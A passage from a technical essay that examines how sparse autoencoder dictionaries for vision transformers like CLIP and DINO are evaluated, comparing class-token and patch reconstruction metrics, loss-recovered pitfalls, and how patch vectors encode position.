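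The rest may come from how researchers trained and chose the dictionaries. A commenter on Daujotas's first post, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), describes trying a range of L0 values on language models with 512 dimensions and picking 20 to 100 because those features looked clearest. The low L0 of a language dictionary can therefore be partly a choice, which researchers can also make for vision. The layer 9 dictionary's L0 of 122 is only 2 to 6 times the values for GPT-2, and Joseph and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries that allow 64 features per token and explain 68 to 83 per cent of the variance. Without GPT-2 and CLIP dictionaries of equal accuracy, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to vision itself.

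*Prisma* also cites a figure of 122,631 active features for an outside dictionary, apparently one of Daujotas's. This can't be an L0, and it doesn't match the figures Daujotas published. Daujotas's first dictionary has 163,840 features, of which only about 58,000 activate on any image in the dataset, and the post gives no L0 for it. The second has 81,920 features, of which 60,620 are alive and an average of about 60 are active on an image. That average, for a vector that summarises a whole image, is close to GPT-2's range.

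## Which kind of token is reconstructed more accurately?

At equal sparsity, the published dictionaries for CLIP B/32 reconstruct class tokens more accurately than patch tokens. The difference is large in the early layers and small in the last few. The ReLU dictionaries in *Prisma* appear to show the opposite, but their sparsity is not equal. At layer 11, the class-token dictionary explains 65 per cent of the variance with an L0 of 386, while the patch dictionary explains 99 per cent with an L0 of 829.

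The 65 per cent reflects poor training, not a property of the class token. Joseph and colleagues also trained a TopK dictionary on class tokens from the same layer, and it explains 84 per cent of the variance with only 64 active features, a sixth as many as the ReLU dictionary. The sparsity penalty can't explain the low figure, because the ReLU dictionary's λ was 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of the value for the all-token dictionary at that layer, which explains 98.4 per cent. With almost no penalty, a ReLU dictionary can copy its input by using two features per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values. This would take 1,536 of the 49,152 available features, with no more than 768 active on any token. Since the dictionary still lost 35 per cent of the variance, it must have trained too briefly, used unsuitable settings, or fitted its training images too closely.

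The patch dictionary's 99 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the dictionary uses 829 active features to describe a vector of 768 numbers. The explained variance depends heavily on the number of active features. At layer 10, where λ was 10⁻⁴, the patch dictionary had only 89 active features (L0) and explained 72 per cent of the variance, while those at layers 9 and 11 each had more than 800 and explained 99 per cent.

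### Class tokens and patches with 64 features each

TopK dictionaries allow a fairer comparison because they fix the number of active features. *Prisma* gives figures for class tokens, and the steering paper, also by Joseph and colleagues, gives figures that are most likely for patches. Both sets of dictionaries cover the residual stream of B/32, with k = 64 and 49,152 features. The table also shows cosine similarity, which is 1 when the reconstruction points in the same direction as the original vector and 0 when the two are at a right angle.

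| Layer | Class token, explained variance (%) | Patches, explained variance (%) | Class token, cosine | Patches, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83 | 0.994 | 0.888 |
| 2 | 96 | 68 | 0.990 | 0.779 |
| 3 | 95 | 70 | 0.984 | 0.790 |
| 4 | 94 | 80 | 0.975 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 93 | 69 | 0.970 | 0.791 |
| 6 | 92 | 78 | 0.964 | 0.863 |
| 7 | 90 | 79 | 0.951 | 0.881 |
| 8 | 87 | 81 | 0.930 | 0.897 |
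| 9 | 85 | 83 | 0.918 | 0.906 |
| 10 | 86 | 82 | 0.931 | 0.893 |
| 11 | 84 | 78 | 0.919 | 0.883 |

The TopK dictionaries in the steering paper are probably patch dictionaries. The paper labels their table "all patches", which in *Prisma* means the class token and the patches together, but *Prisma* lists released TopK dictionaries only for class tokens and for patches, not for all tokens.

The release list is better evidence for this than the table's layer 11 row. That row seems to support it because putting the reconstruction back into the model leaves CLIP's output unchanged. CLIP reads its output from the class token alone, so replacing that token with an imperfect copy would have changed the output. However, the output is also unchanged at every earlier layer, where the patches do influence it. The evaluation may therefore not have inserted the reconstructions at all, in which case the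 layer 11 row is not evidence for this. Even if the dictionaries do cover all tokens, 49 of every 50 vectors are patches, so the figures would probably change little.

The class token is reconstructed more accurately at every layer, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The patch figures rise from 70 per cent at layer 3 to 80 at layer 4, then fall to 69 at layer 5. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its content is unlikely to change this abruptly. Uneven training is a more plausible cause. If a better-trained patch dictionary at layer 5 could reach 80 per cent, the gap there would be 13 points instead of 24. From layer 8 onwards the gap is 2 to 6 points, which differences between training runs could easily produce.

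The class token is reconstructed more accurately than patch tokens in early layers, probably because it varies little there. At layer 1, the TopK class-token dictionary explains 96 per cent of the variance although fewer than 5 per cent of its features are alive. By layer 9, nearly all of them are alive and the explained variance has fallen to 85 per cent.

The fall with depth may partly depend on dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach and colleagues, reports class-token results for CLIP L/14 at 336 pixels with k = 20. With an expansion factor of 1, their plain BatchTopK dictionaries explain 74.7 per cent of the variance at layer 11 and 67.2 per cent at layer 23. With an expansion factor of 64, the order reverses, to 73.5 per cent at layer 11 and 76.8 per cent at layer 23. Late class tokens seem to contain many features that each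 appear in only some images, and a wide dictionary can represent more of them.

### Unequal L0

Allowing more active features for one kind of token than the other can reverse the comparison. Suppose a token is the sum of five features at right angles to each other, with activations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its squared length is 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 55. A dictionary that keeps the two largest features reproduces 41 of the 55, or 75 per cent, and one that keeps the four largest reproduces 54, or 98 per cent. With two features for class tokens and four for patches, the patches would therefore score 23 points higher even if the vectors were identical.

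Joseph and colleagues' all-token dictionaries for the MLP output at layer 3 are a real example. Only the penalty changes from row to row.

| λ | L0 | Explained variance (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 417 | 77.7 | 0.905 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 573 | 82.3 | 0.924 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 973 | 88.6 | 0.952 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,978 | 98.2 | 0.993 |

*Prisma*'s all-token dictionaries for DINO show a similar effect. The layer 8 dictionary explains 90 per cent of the variance with an L0 of 530, while those at layers 7 and 9 explain 98 and 99 per cent with L0s of about 1,100.

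Setting the same k for two dictionaries doesn't guarantee the same L0. BatchTopK chooses the largest activations in a batch during training, but afterwards it normally uses a fixed threshold for each feature, so that a token's result doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. Pach and colleagues set k = 20 and measured L0 values between 19.2 and 25.1 in use. For one series of dictionaries on the final projection, they report explained variance of 31.3 per cent at k = 1, 60.6 at k = 10, 66.8 at k = 20 and 74.9 at k = 50. (The caption gives an expansion factor of 16 for this series, but the k = 20 row matches their results for an expansion factor of 1.) Around k = 20, a few extra active features therefore add about one or two percentage points, which is as large as some of the late-layer gaps between class tokens and patches in B/32.

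### Unequal variance

Explained variance is a proportion of each token type's own variance, so equal percentages can correspond to very different errors. If patch tokens have a variance of 100 and class tokens a variance of 10, explaining 90 per cent of each leaves an error of 10 on the patches and 1 on the class tokens. If the error were 1 on both, the patches would appear to be reconstructed better, with 99 per cent of their variance explained against 90 per cent for the class tokens.

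The percentage is more useful for judging how much of the difference between images the features capture. The absolute error is closer to what the next layer receives, although layer normalisation rescales every token before that layer uses it. The published tables for B/32 don't give the total variance for each kind of token, so readers can't convert one measure into the other.

Unlike explained variance, cosine similarity includes the part that all the vectors share, so it can be high even when a dictionary captures little of what distinguishes them. Suppose every class token is an average vector of length 10 plus an image-specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. A dictionary that always returns the average explains none of the variance, but its cosine similarity is 10/√101, or 0.995. *Prisma*'s ReLU dictionary for class tokens at layer 0 explains 82 per cent of the variance with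 a cosine of 0.980, while its TopK patch dictionary at layer 8 explains 81 per cent with a cosine of only 0.897. Early class tokens all lie near their average, so even a mediocre reconstruction points in nearly the right direction.

Subtracting the average of each kind of token before computing the cosine would remove this advantage. Without that step, the cosine columns of the k = 64 comparison are weak evidence that class tokens are easier to reconstruct, especially in the early layers.

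### Unequal training data

More training data usually helps a dictionary learn each direction more precisely. If a learned direction is off by an angle θ, it reproduces at most cos²θ of the variance along the true direction, which is 88 per cent for an error of 20 degrees and 99 per cent for 5 degrees. Sampling errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing the error from 20 degrees to 5 takes about 16 times as many examples. Each B/32 image supplies 49 patch tokens and only one class token, so a patch dictionary could easily have 16 times as many training examples as a class-token dictionary.

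More training data would therefore favour the patches, so it can't explain the class token's lead at k = 64. Repeated training on the same images could favour the class token if the evaluation used those images, because its dictionary would have had many chances to fit them. Evaluating both dictionaries on images that neither was trained on would remove this doubt.

### Averages over mixed tokens

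An all-token dictionary usually has a single explained variance for all tokens together, which is almost no guide to how well it reconstructs the class token, because each image has only one class token among many patches. *Prisma*'s all-token dictionary for layer 11 explains 98.4 per cent of the variance. If class tokens vary as much as patches and the two kinds have the same average, the dictionary would reach that figure by explaining 99.4 per cent of the variance in patches and only 50 per cent in class tokens.

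*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) has the same limitation. It studies cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but use sparse features to predict what later layers compute. It reports CLIP's classification accuracy separately for replacing class tokens, patch tokens or both, but averages cosine similarity, squared error and explained variance over all tokens. In B/16, the class token makes up half a per cent of the tokens averaged.

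The distance between the average class token and the average patch can also inflate the figure. If a share p of the tokens are class tokens and the two averages lie a distance d apart, the total variance includes

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

on top of the variance within each group. Take a variance of 10 within each group and a distance of 20. In B/32, where p is 1/50, the extra term is 7.84 and the total is 17.84. A dictionary that learns only to tell class tokens from patches, and nothing about any image, would then explain 44 per cent. In B/16, where p is 1/197, the same dictionary would explain 17 per cent. The number of patches per image alone can therefore change the result.

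Computing explained variance separately for class tokens and patches, each around its own average, fixes this. It takes almost no extra work because all the required vectors are already available in the evaluation.

### Patches with large norms

Even among patches, a few tokens can account for most of the squared error. Outlier tokens have much larger norms than ordinary patches, and squaring the error increases the difference. Suppose an image has 98 patches of norm 10 and 2 of norm 100, and the dictionary makes a 10 per cent error on each. The error then has norm 1 for each ordinary patch and 10 for each outlier. The squared errors add up to 98 for the ordinary patches and 200 for the outliers, so 2 per cent of the patches account for 67 per cent of the total.

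A norm of 100 is realistic for CLIP. Ro and colleagues count a patch as an outlier if its norm exceeds 60 in B/16 or 100 in the two L/14 models.

Outliers can also make a poor dictionary look good. In the same image, the squared lengths of the patches add up to 29,800, and the two outliers account for 20,000 of that. If the average vector is zero, a dictionary that reconstructs only the outliers and returns zero for the other 98 patches explains 67 per cent of the variance. Joseph and colleagues' patch figures for B/32 may be raised or lowered by outliers, which could be easier or harder to reconstruct than ordinary patches. Class tokens from one layer don't have this problem if their lengths are similar.

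Normalising the vectors can prevent this, depending on the method. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains TopK dictionaries on all tokens and normalises the inputs to zero mean and unit variance. If it normalises each vector separately, every token has the same length and the two outliers in the example supply 2 per cent of the error. If it uses one mean and one variance for the whole dataset, the outliers stay ten times as long as the rest. The paper measures unexplained variance so that it can compare layers and models of different scales, but this doesn't remove differences in scale between tokens within a layer. A percentage from a dictionary trained on normalised vectors therefore isn't directly comparable with *Prisma*'s.

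### Evidence from DINOv2

No published comparison on CLIP appears to match sparsity, training data and normalisation for both kinds of token. A result from DINOv2 suggests that not every token with whole-image information is easy to reconstruct. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compares four dictionaries on two versions of DINOv2-small, the original and one with register tokens. Registers are extra learned tokens that, like the class token, belong to no square of the image. For each version, one dictionary was trained on all tokens and a second on a special group, which was the outlier patches in the original and the registers in the other version. The two dictionaries trained on special groups have the lowest cosine similarity, at about 0.63.

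The outliers and registers were not reconstructed well, even though they carry whole-image information. This could be because there are far fewer of these tokens than patches to train on. The features in the outlier and register dictionaries also activate slightly more often, which suggests that they are less specialised. CLIP's early class tokens are easy to reconstruct, probably because they vary little, but not every token that summarises an image has that advantage.

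In the same experiment, which dictionary looks best depends on the measure. The full dictionary for the version with registers has the highest explained variance, 80.9 per cent, while the full dictionary for the original model has the highest cosine similarity. The measures can disagree because only cosine similarity depends on the average vector, which may differ between the two models.

### Error by position in the image

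In *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), border patches have lower reconstruction error throughout training. L0 can't explain the difference because k is fixed at 32, and the number of training vectors can't explain it because each position supplies one per image. The training data may still contain more examples of the directions needed to reconstruct border patches, because sky and grass often fill many patches at once.

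The plots show raw squared error, so higher error in the centre could mean either that a dictionary reconstructs central patches less well or that those patches vary more. For example, if the variance is 20 in the centre and 10 at the border, a dictionary that explains 80 per cent of the variance at both leaves an error of 4 in the centre and 2 at the border. Calculating explained variance for each position, around that position's average, would distinguish the two explanations.

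The pattern is slightly surprising because outliers have large norms, which should raise the squared error near the border. Ro and colleagues describe earlier work that found outliers mainly in uninformative areas such as the background, which often lies near the border. Either the outliers are too few to matter in this average, or the dictionaries reconstruct them well.

Two newer papers do not answer the question. In 2025, Joseph and colleagues mapped L0, but not error, over the image grid, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* averages its errors over all positions. The 2024 plots also leave out the class token, whose error would have been especially useful because the same dictionary processes both kinds of token with the same k.

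### Reading a high figure without its L0

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on photographs that were not used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder has 8,192 features and uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. It reconstructs vectors from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that Sharma fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft. ConvNeXt-Tiny has no class token, but its last stage produces a 7 × 7 grid of 768-dimensional vectors, the same shape as the patches of CLIP B/32.

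The explained variance of 0.9978 is higher than any in *Prisma*, but the paper gives no L0. This result would be remarkable with 30 active features, but with 800 it would be close to what *Prisma*'s patch dictionaries achieve. A dictionary of this size could reach 1 by copying the input with at most 768 active features. The explained variance alone therefore doesn't show that the features are a sparse representation, as the paper describes them.

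The loss function suggests that the penalty was weak. Its coefficient of 0.01 looks large next to *Prisma*'s values, but it multiplies the mean of the 8,192 activations instead of their sum. If the squared error is likewise a mean over the 768 dimensions, as is usual, multiplying the whole loss by 768 gives

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2 + \frac{768 \times 0.01}{8192}\sum_j f_j(v)$$

The coefficient on the sum is about 0.0009. If the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the penalty removes only activations below about 0.0005, half the coefficient. Strong activations in this dictionary are thousands of times larger. When Sharma blurred the region around a feature's most active patch, the activation fell by 1.58 on average. Many weak features could therefore remain active on each patch.

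L0 could still be low. The network only has to tell 70 families apart, so the vectors in its last stage may vary in fewer ways than CLIP's, and fewer features might be enough to reconstruct them. Reporting the average number of active features on the test photographs would show whether this is true. Reporting explained variance at several values of λ would be even more useful, because readers could compare this dictionary with others at the same L0.

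### What the unexplained part contains

Joseph et al. and Pach et al. measure the size of the unexplained part, ε(v), but don't examine what it contains. Some of it can be harmless. An L1 penalty makes every activation slightly too small, so part of the error comes from the reconstructed vector being too short. This may help explain why, in the patch dictionary for layer 10, ReLU reaches only 72 per cent with an L0 of 89, while TopK reaches 82 per cent with an L0 of 64. Refitting the sizes of the same active features without the penalty would show how much of the error comes from this shrinkage.

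Other parts of the error contain real information, and Pach and colleagues' results give a rough idea of their size for class tokens at the final projection. In their narrowest dictionaries, raising k from 20 to 50 cuts the unexplained share from 33.2 to 25.1 per cent, so about a quarter of the error at k = 20 is information that the dictionary can represent with more active features. Widening the plain BatchTopK dictionary 64 times while keeping k at 20 cuts the unexplained share from 29.9 to 20.9 per cent, which suggests that about 30 per cent of the narrow dictionary's error comes from having too few directions.

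At layer 11 of 24, widening the dictionary doesn't improve reconstruction. The unexplained share is 25.3 per cent with an expansion factor of 1 and 26.5 per cent with a factor of 64. The unexplained part may be spread thinly over many dimensions, which 20 features can't cover however wide the dictionary is. A lack of training images could also prevent the wide dictionary from learning useful new directions. Raising k would help to distinguish these explanations, because a larger k should recover thinly spread variation even with a narrow dictionary.

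The size of ε(v) also doesn't show whether the missing part is important. If the difference between a person with glasses and one without accounts for 0.5 per cent of the variance, a dictionary that loses it entirely could still explain 99.5 per cent. A direct test would be to train a simple classifier on ε(v) alone. If it could predict the objects in an image from the class token's ε(v), or a patch's position from the patch's ε(v), the dictionary would have missed that information. Running the test on both kinds of token would show whether their dictionaries miss different information even when they explain the same percentage of the variance.

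Some of ε(v) may be useless to the model. Several of *Prisma*'s class-token dictionaries slightly reduce CLIP's loss when their reconstructions replace the original vectors, and Joseph and colleagues suggest the dictionaries may be removing noise.

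## What happens to the model's output when the reconstruction is put back?

To find out whether the part a dictionary misses matters to the model, researchers run the model again with the reconstruction in place of the original vectors and measure a loss on the final output. For CLIP this is usually a classification loss. CLIP compares each image with one caption per class, and the loss is low when the correct class gets a high probability. Another run, with the layer's vectors set to zero, shows how bad the output becomes when the later layers receive no information. Loss recovered combines the three results:

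$$\frac{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

For *Prisma*'s TopK class-token dictionary at layer 11 of CLIP B/32, the loss is 6.7622 with the original vectors, 6.9086 with zeros and 6.7578 with the reconstruction. The score is then

$$\frac{6.9086 - 6.7578}{6.9086 - 6.7622} = \frac{0.1508}{0.1464} = 1.03$$

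or 103 per cent. The model did slightly better with the reconstruction than with its own vectors, even though the dictionary misses 16 per cent of their variance. The ReLU class-token dictionary for the same layer, which misses 35 per cent, recovers only 84 per cent of the loss.

### Replacing tokens that the model no longer reads

A patch dictionary at layer 11, CLIP's last layer, scores 100 per cent however bad it is, because CLIP never uses the patch tokens which that layer outputs. In *Prisma*'s table, the loss doesn't change when the reconstruction replaces those tokens.

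The score of 100 per cent means that the zeroed run must have removed the class token as well as the patches. Zeroing only the patches at layer 11 would leave the loss unchanged, as the reconstruction does, and the formula would give 0/0. The reconstruction and zeroed runs therefore changed different tokens.

Class-token dictionaries have a milder version of this problem in early layers. The early class token holds little information about the image, and later attention layers can still add information to it from the untouched patches. For example, zeroing every token might raise the loss from 2 to 7, while zeroing only the class token raises it to 2.2. A class-token reconstruction with a loss of 2.1 then recovers 98 per cent of the loss measured against zeroing every token, but 50 per cent measured against zeroing only the class token. The second figure is more informative because its baseline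 removes only the token that the dictionary reconstructs.

### What a loss of 6.76 means

A model that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.908. Zeroing the whole residual stream gives almost exactly this loss, because only the later layers' fixed biases then contribute to the output, which is the same for every image. CLIP's original loss is only 0.146 lower. Taken literally, that loss means the correct class typically gets a probability of 0.116 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a uniform guess. However, CLIP B/32 models identify most ImageNet photographs correctly.

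The likely explanation is that the evaluation left out CLIP's temperature. CLIP measures the match between image and caption by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. Before converting the similarities to probabilities it multiplies them by a learned factor, which is around 100 in trained models. Without that factor, even an ideal model, with a similarity of 1 for the correct caption and −1 for the other 999, would have a loss of 4.91. For the small differences in similarity that CLIP produces, the loss without the factor is roughly

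$$L \approx \ln 1000 - (s_{\text{correct}} - \bar s)$$

where s is the similarity to the correct caption and s̄ is the average over all captions. A loss of 6.762 implies that the correct caption leads the average by about 0.146, which is a plausible gap for CLIP.

This approximation also shows that, without the temperature, the loss depends on the correct caption's lead over the average caption and hardly at all on its lead over the highest-scoring wrong caption. For example, a photograph of a beagle might have a similarity of 0.30 to "beagle", 0.28 to "basset hound" and 0.15 to every other caption. If the reconstruction changes the first two to 0.31 and 0.32, CLIP gives the wrong answer. The loss still falls by 0.01 without the temperature, whereas with a factor of 100 it rises from 0.13 to 1.31.

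Joseph and colleagues report losses on two different scales in their steering paper. Their TopK table has the same original loss as the *Prisma* example, 6.762, while their table for ReLU dictionaries on MLP outputs has original losses near 3.41 and zeroed losses of up to 16.3. Similarities without a temperature can't produce the second set. With 1,000 classes, the loss would lie between 4.91 and 8.91, and no realistic number of classes would allow 16.3. The evaluation probably multiplied the similarities by some factor or used unnormalized vectors, whose lengths would have the same effect.

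The paper describes a softmax over dot products for its steering experiments but mentions no temperature, so the question remains open. The evaluation code may also have changed between the two tables. A contributor to the Prisma library describes working on its evaluation workflow in *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025). Even 3.41 looks high for a model that classifies most images correctly, so it may not be CLIP's own loss either. In *ViSAEBench*, a suite of seven measures for comparing sparse autoencoders on vision transformers, Gohil, Sheng and Feng point out that the field has no standard protocol for such comparisons.

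### The same percentage can hide different damage

Loss recovered also depends on how much damage zeroing does. Zeroing the residual stream does nearly the same damage at every layer because it removes everything. Zeroing one layer's MLP output leaves the rest of the stream in place, and the damage varies widely from layer to layer. The table gives Joseph and colleagues' results for the strongest penalty they list, with all tokens replaced.

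| Layer | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction | Loss with MLP output zeroed | Increase caused by reconstruction | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 0.089 | 90.4 |
| 1 | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 1.107 | 91.4 |
| 2 | 3.411 | 3.541 | 6.176 | 0.130 | 95.3 |
| 3 | 3.415 | 3.497 | 4.581 | 0.082 | 92.9 |
| 4 | 3.409 | 3.481 | 4.789 | 0.072 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 3.409 | 3.470 | 5.142 | 0.061 | 96.5 |

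The dictionary for layer 1 scores slightly higher than the one for layer 0 but does twelve times as much harm. Its score is high because zeroing the layer 1 MLP is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The cosine similarity between the original and new image vectors shows the difference better, at 0.978 for layer 0 and 0.897 for layer 1.

### A loss that never moves

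In Joseph and colleagues' TopK table, the loss is 6.762 both before and after the replacement at every layer from 1 to 11, although the dictionaries miss between 17 and 32 per cent of the variance. An unchanged loss would be expected at layer 11 if only the patches were replaced, but it isn't believable at layer 2, where nine more layers of attention still read the patches. In the other table, replacing a single MLP output at layer 1, with 18 per cent of its variance missing, visibly changed the image vector. Rounding doesn't explain the result, since a change the size of the 0.0044 in the *Prisma* example would show at three decimal places.

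The evaluation may have added the error term ε(v) back to the reconstruction. Their sum is the original vector, so the output would be identical at every layer. Researchers often keep ε(v) when they delete individual features so that everything else stays intact.

The results of the paper's deletion experiments suggest that plain reconstructions did not replace the stream in those runs. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, CLIP's accuracy is 68.81 per cent. Deleting random features from the TopK dictionaries left it at exactly 68.81 per cent at eleven of twelve layers. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, accuracy stayed at exactly 92.78 per cent at all twelve. Plain reconstructions should have changed at least a few predictions at most layers. The loss evaluation may have used the same code path, or it may have failed to insert the reconstructions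 for some other reason. Either way, its scores of 100 per cent are not evidence that the dictionaries preserve the information CLIP uses.

### Reconstructions that lower the loss

*Prisma*'s TopK class-token dictionaries lower CLIP's loss from layer 7 onwards, and the all-token dictionaries lower DINO's loss at several layers. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries remove noise. A dictionary with 64 active features can only represent patterns that recur across many images, so it might discard random variation that interferes with classification.

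The loss could also fall because of how it is computed. Suppose 6 per cent of the image vector's squared length has almost no effect on its match with any caption. If the reconstruction drops that part, scaling the vector back to length one makes every similarity about 3 per cent larger. The correct caption's lead over the average also grows by 3 per cent, and loss recovered comes out at 103 per cent. The order of the captions hasn't changed, so CLIP gives the same answer for every image. The beagle example shows that the loss can fall while the answers get worse.

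A third explanation is that the dictionaries specialise in ImageNet. CLIP learned from captions on the open web, which mention places, styles, brands and much else that ImageNet's class names leave out. A dictionary trained on ImageNet will mostly learn what varies within ImageNet, so its reconstructions may lose information that is noise when classifying ImageNet photographs but useful for other tasks. The release page that appears to match the layer 11 example, a *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, lists 110 million training images, which would be about 86 passes over ImageNet.

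The quickest way to test the second explanation would be to measure classification accuracy, because multiplying all similarities by the same positive number doesn't change which caption ranks first. If accuracy stays the same or falls while the loss improves, the improvement comes from the loss scale. If accuracy rises, researchers could repeat the test on photographs and captions from outside ImageNet, where real denoising should still help but a dictionary specialised in ImageNet should make results worse. They could also replace ε(v) with a random vector of the same length. If that lowers the loss as much as removing ε(v) does, the dictionary has not usefully separated out noise.

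Discarding part of the vector doesn't improve the output by itself. The ReLU class-token dictionary at layer 11 discards more than the TopK dictionary, and it shrinks the correct caption's lead over the average from about 0.15 to 0.12, so some of what it discards is clearly useful. None of the 24 MLP-output dictionaries in the steering paper lowers the loss either, though they cover only layers 0 to 5 and use a different loss scale.

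The DINO results need separate checking because DINO was trained without labels or captions, so measuring a classification loss requires adding a classifier. A small fall in that loss means little unless the classifier works well. CLIP's missing temperature can't explain a fall in DINO's loss, but a badly scaled classifier could have a similar effect.

### A fair test for patch dictionaries

A patch dictionary has to be tested at a layer whose patch tokens still affect the model's output. In CLIP B/32, the last such point is the output of layer 10, because the class token attends to those patches in layer 11. Testing at an earlier layer is more demanding. Gandelsman and colleagues found that most of the direct contributions to the image vector enter the class token in the last four attention layers. If B/32 follows the same pattern, nearly all of that information has yet to pass from the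 patches to the class token at the output of layer 7.

The test should replace only the patch tokens with their reconstructions and leave the class token unchanged. The baseline should also remove only the patch tokens, preferably by setting each one to the average patch vector for its position. Later layers never receive a vector of zeros in normal use, so zeroing may cause damage unrelated to the missing information. The average vector is closer to their normal input, and a dictionary can outperform this baseline only by preserving something about the particular image.

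Even this test covers only the patch information that CLIP passes to its class token. A patch might show exactly where a dog's ear ends, but CLIP could ignore that detail when matching the whole image with a caption. Segmentation, which labels every part of an image, would show whether a dictionary keeps such details. Researchers could train a simple classifier to label the original patch vectors, freeze it, and run it on the reconstructions. The drop in accuracy would measure what the dictionary lost, and the test would work at any layer, including the last.

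Other models allow a direct test of patch reconstructions. SigLIP's pooling head uses every final patch, so a bad patch dictionary at the last layer would change its output. LLaVA's language model takes CLIP's patch vectors as input, and researchers could measure how much worse it predicts the correct answer when given reconstructions instead.

All these tests score the dictionary as a whole, and a dictionary can score well even if many of its features have no effect on the model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) describes a test of single features. One feature of a patch dictionary activated on a blue jay's wing, and the other patches that activated it most strongly showed only blue feathers. Suppressing the feature's direction in the model's vectors shifted a classifier's predictions away from blue-feathered species.

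## Where do patch vectors keep position, and when do they carry whole-image information?

In the supervised and DINOv2 models that researchers have examined layer by layer, patch vectors encode their exact position in the image in early layers but only a rough position in late ones. A few patch vectors, called outlier tokens, lose much of their local information and carry information about the whole image instead.

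The autoencoder encodes each vector separately, so a dictionary can represent position only if the vectors themselves contain it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, describes training on randomly sampled patch vectors. Shuffling an image's patch vectors before encoding them would reorder the activations without changing their values.

A feature can still activate more in one part of the grid for two reasons. The patch vectors may contain position information, which in CLIP comes from the position vectors added at the input, or the feature's subject may be more common in that part, as sky is near the top of photographs. Both kinds of feature can have the same average activation map. Shuffling the image patches at the input while leaving the position vectors in place distinguishes them, because a sky feature moves with the sky patches and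 a position feature stays where it was.

A class-token dictionary is trained on one vector per image, so its features have no activation maps. The class token can still contain some information about layout, but averaging over patches makes this harder. Suppose each patch vector is the sum of a content part and a position part, and the class token receives a plain average. A dog on the left and a cat on the right contribute dog + left + cat + right. Swapping the two animals gives the same sum, so it doesn't indicate which animal is where. Real models can preserve this information if an attention head gives more weight to patches on the left, or if an MLP combines "dog" and "left" into a separate direction before attention copies it. A class-token dictionary could then learn a feature for a dog on the left, but it would capture only the arrangements that the model represents in this way.

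### Features for rows and columns

The most direct evidence of position features comes from Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. They trained dictionaries of 3,840 features on the residual stream after the first two layers of four Base-size models, including the original DINO. None of the four is a CLIP model, but all add position vectors at the input, as CLIP does.

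Mannes and colleagues took each of the 196 positions in the 14 × 14 grid and chose the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column. Row selectivity is a feature's mean activation in its most active row, divided by its mean over the whole grid. A feature that activates evenly across the grid scores 1, one confined to two rows scores 7, and one confined to a single row scores 14. Neighbouring positions mostly shared features, so the search found only 20 different features in the supervised model and 18 to 24 in the others. In the supervised model, 18 of the 20 each cover one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together these 18 cover the grid.

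Mannes and colleagues then set these features to zero and trained a simple classifier to identify each patch's exact position. With the supervised model's original vectors, the classifier was right for 99.7 per cent of patches. Zeroing the 20 position features reduced this to 22.9 per cent, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1 per cent. Removing only the row features made a patch's row harder to predict but hardly affected predictions of its column, and removing only the column features had the opposite effect.

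The dictionaries don't capture all the position information. When Mannes and colleagues removed the position features and then added back the error term ε(v), the classifier's accuracy rose to between 57 and 93 per cent, depending on the model. So deleting position features but keeping ε(v), as is common in deletion experiments, leaves much of the position information in place.

The models also use this position information. Moving the position features from patch to patch, without changing the image, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points, while matched controls lowered it less. Giving the model wrong positions in this way may do more damage than giving it none.

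Models with rotary position encoding, such as DINOv3, encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares in every layer. The rotation angles depend on each patch's row and column. These models add no position vector to the patches, so position enters the residual stream only through attention. Mannes and colleagues tested four of these models and found the rotations a better target for intervention than dictionary features. In one model, replacing the patch vectors with their reconstructions substantially changed the measured spatial structure, even with no features removed.

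After four layers of these rotary models, a classifier could predict a patch's row or column with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy at the border of the image, but only 14 to 56 per cent in the interior. Rotary embeddings encode only the offset between two patches, and the edge of the image seems to provide a fixed reference point. A patch dictionary for such a model may therefore represent position well at the border but poorly in the interior.

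The effects of removing position are also less lasting in rotary models. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six layers, the later layers rebuilt 50 to 71 per cent of the lost spatial structure. In the four models with position vectors, removing the position features after two layers kept spatial structure low in every later layer.

### Position in later layers

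Position features become broader with depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* finds features in the early layers of a supervised vision transformer that activate on particular rows, columns or single patches. Position features in deeper layers cover larger and less distinct areas, probably because attention has mixed information from different places. Together, the position features still cover the whole grid.

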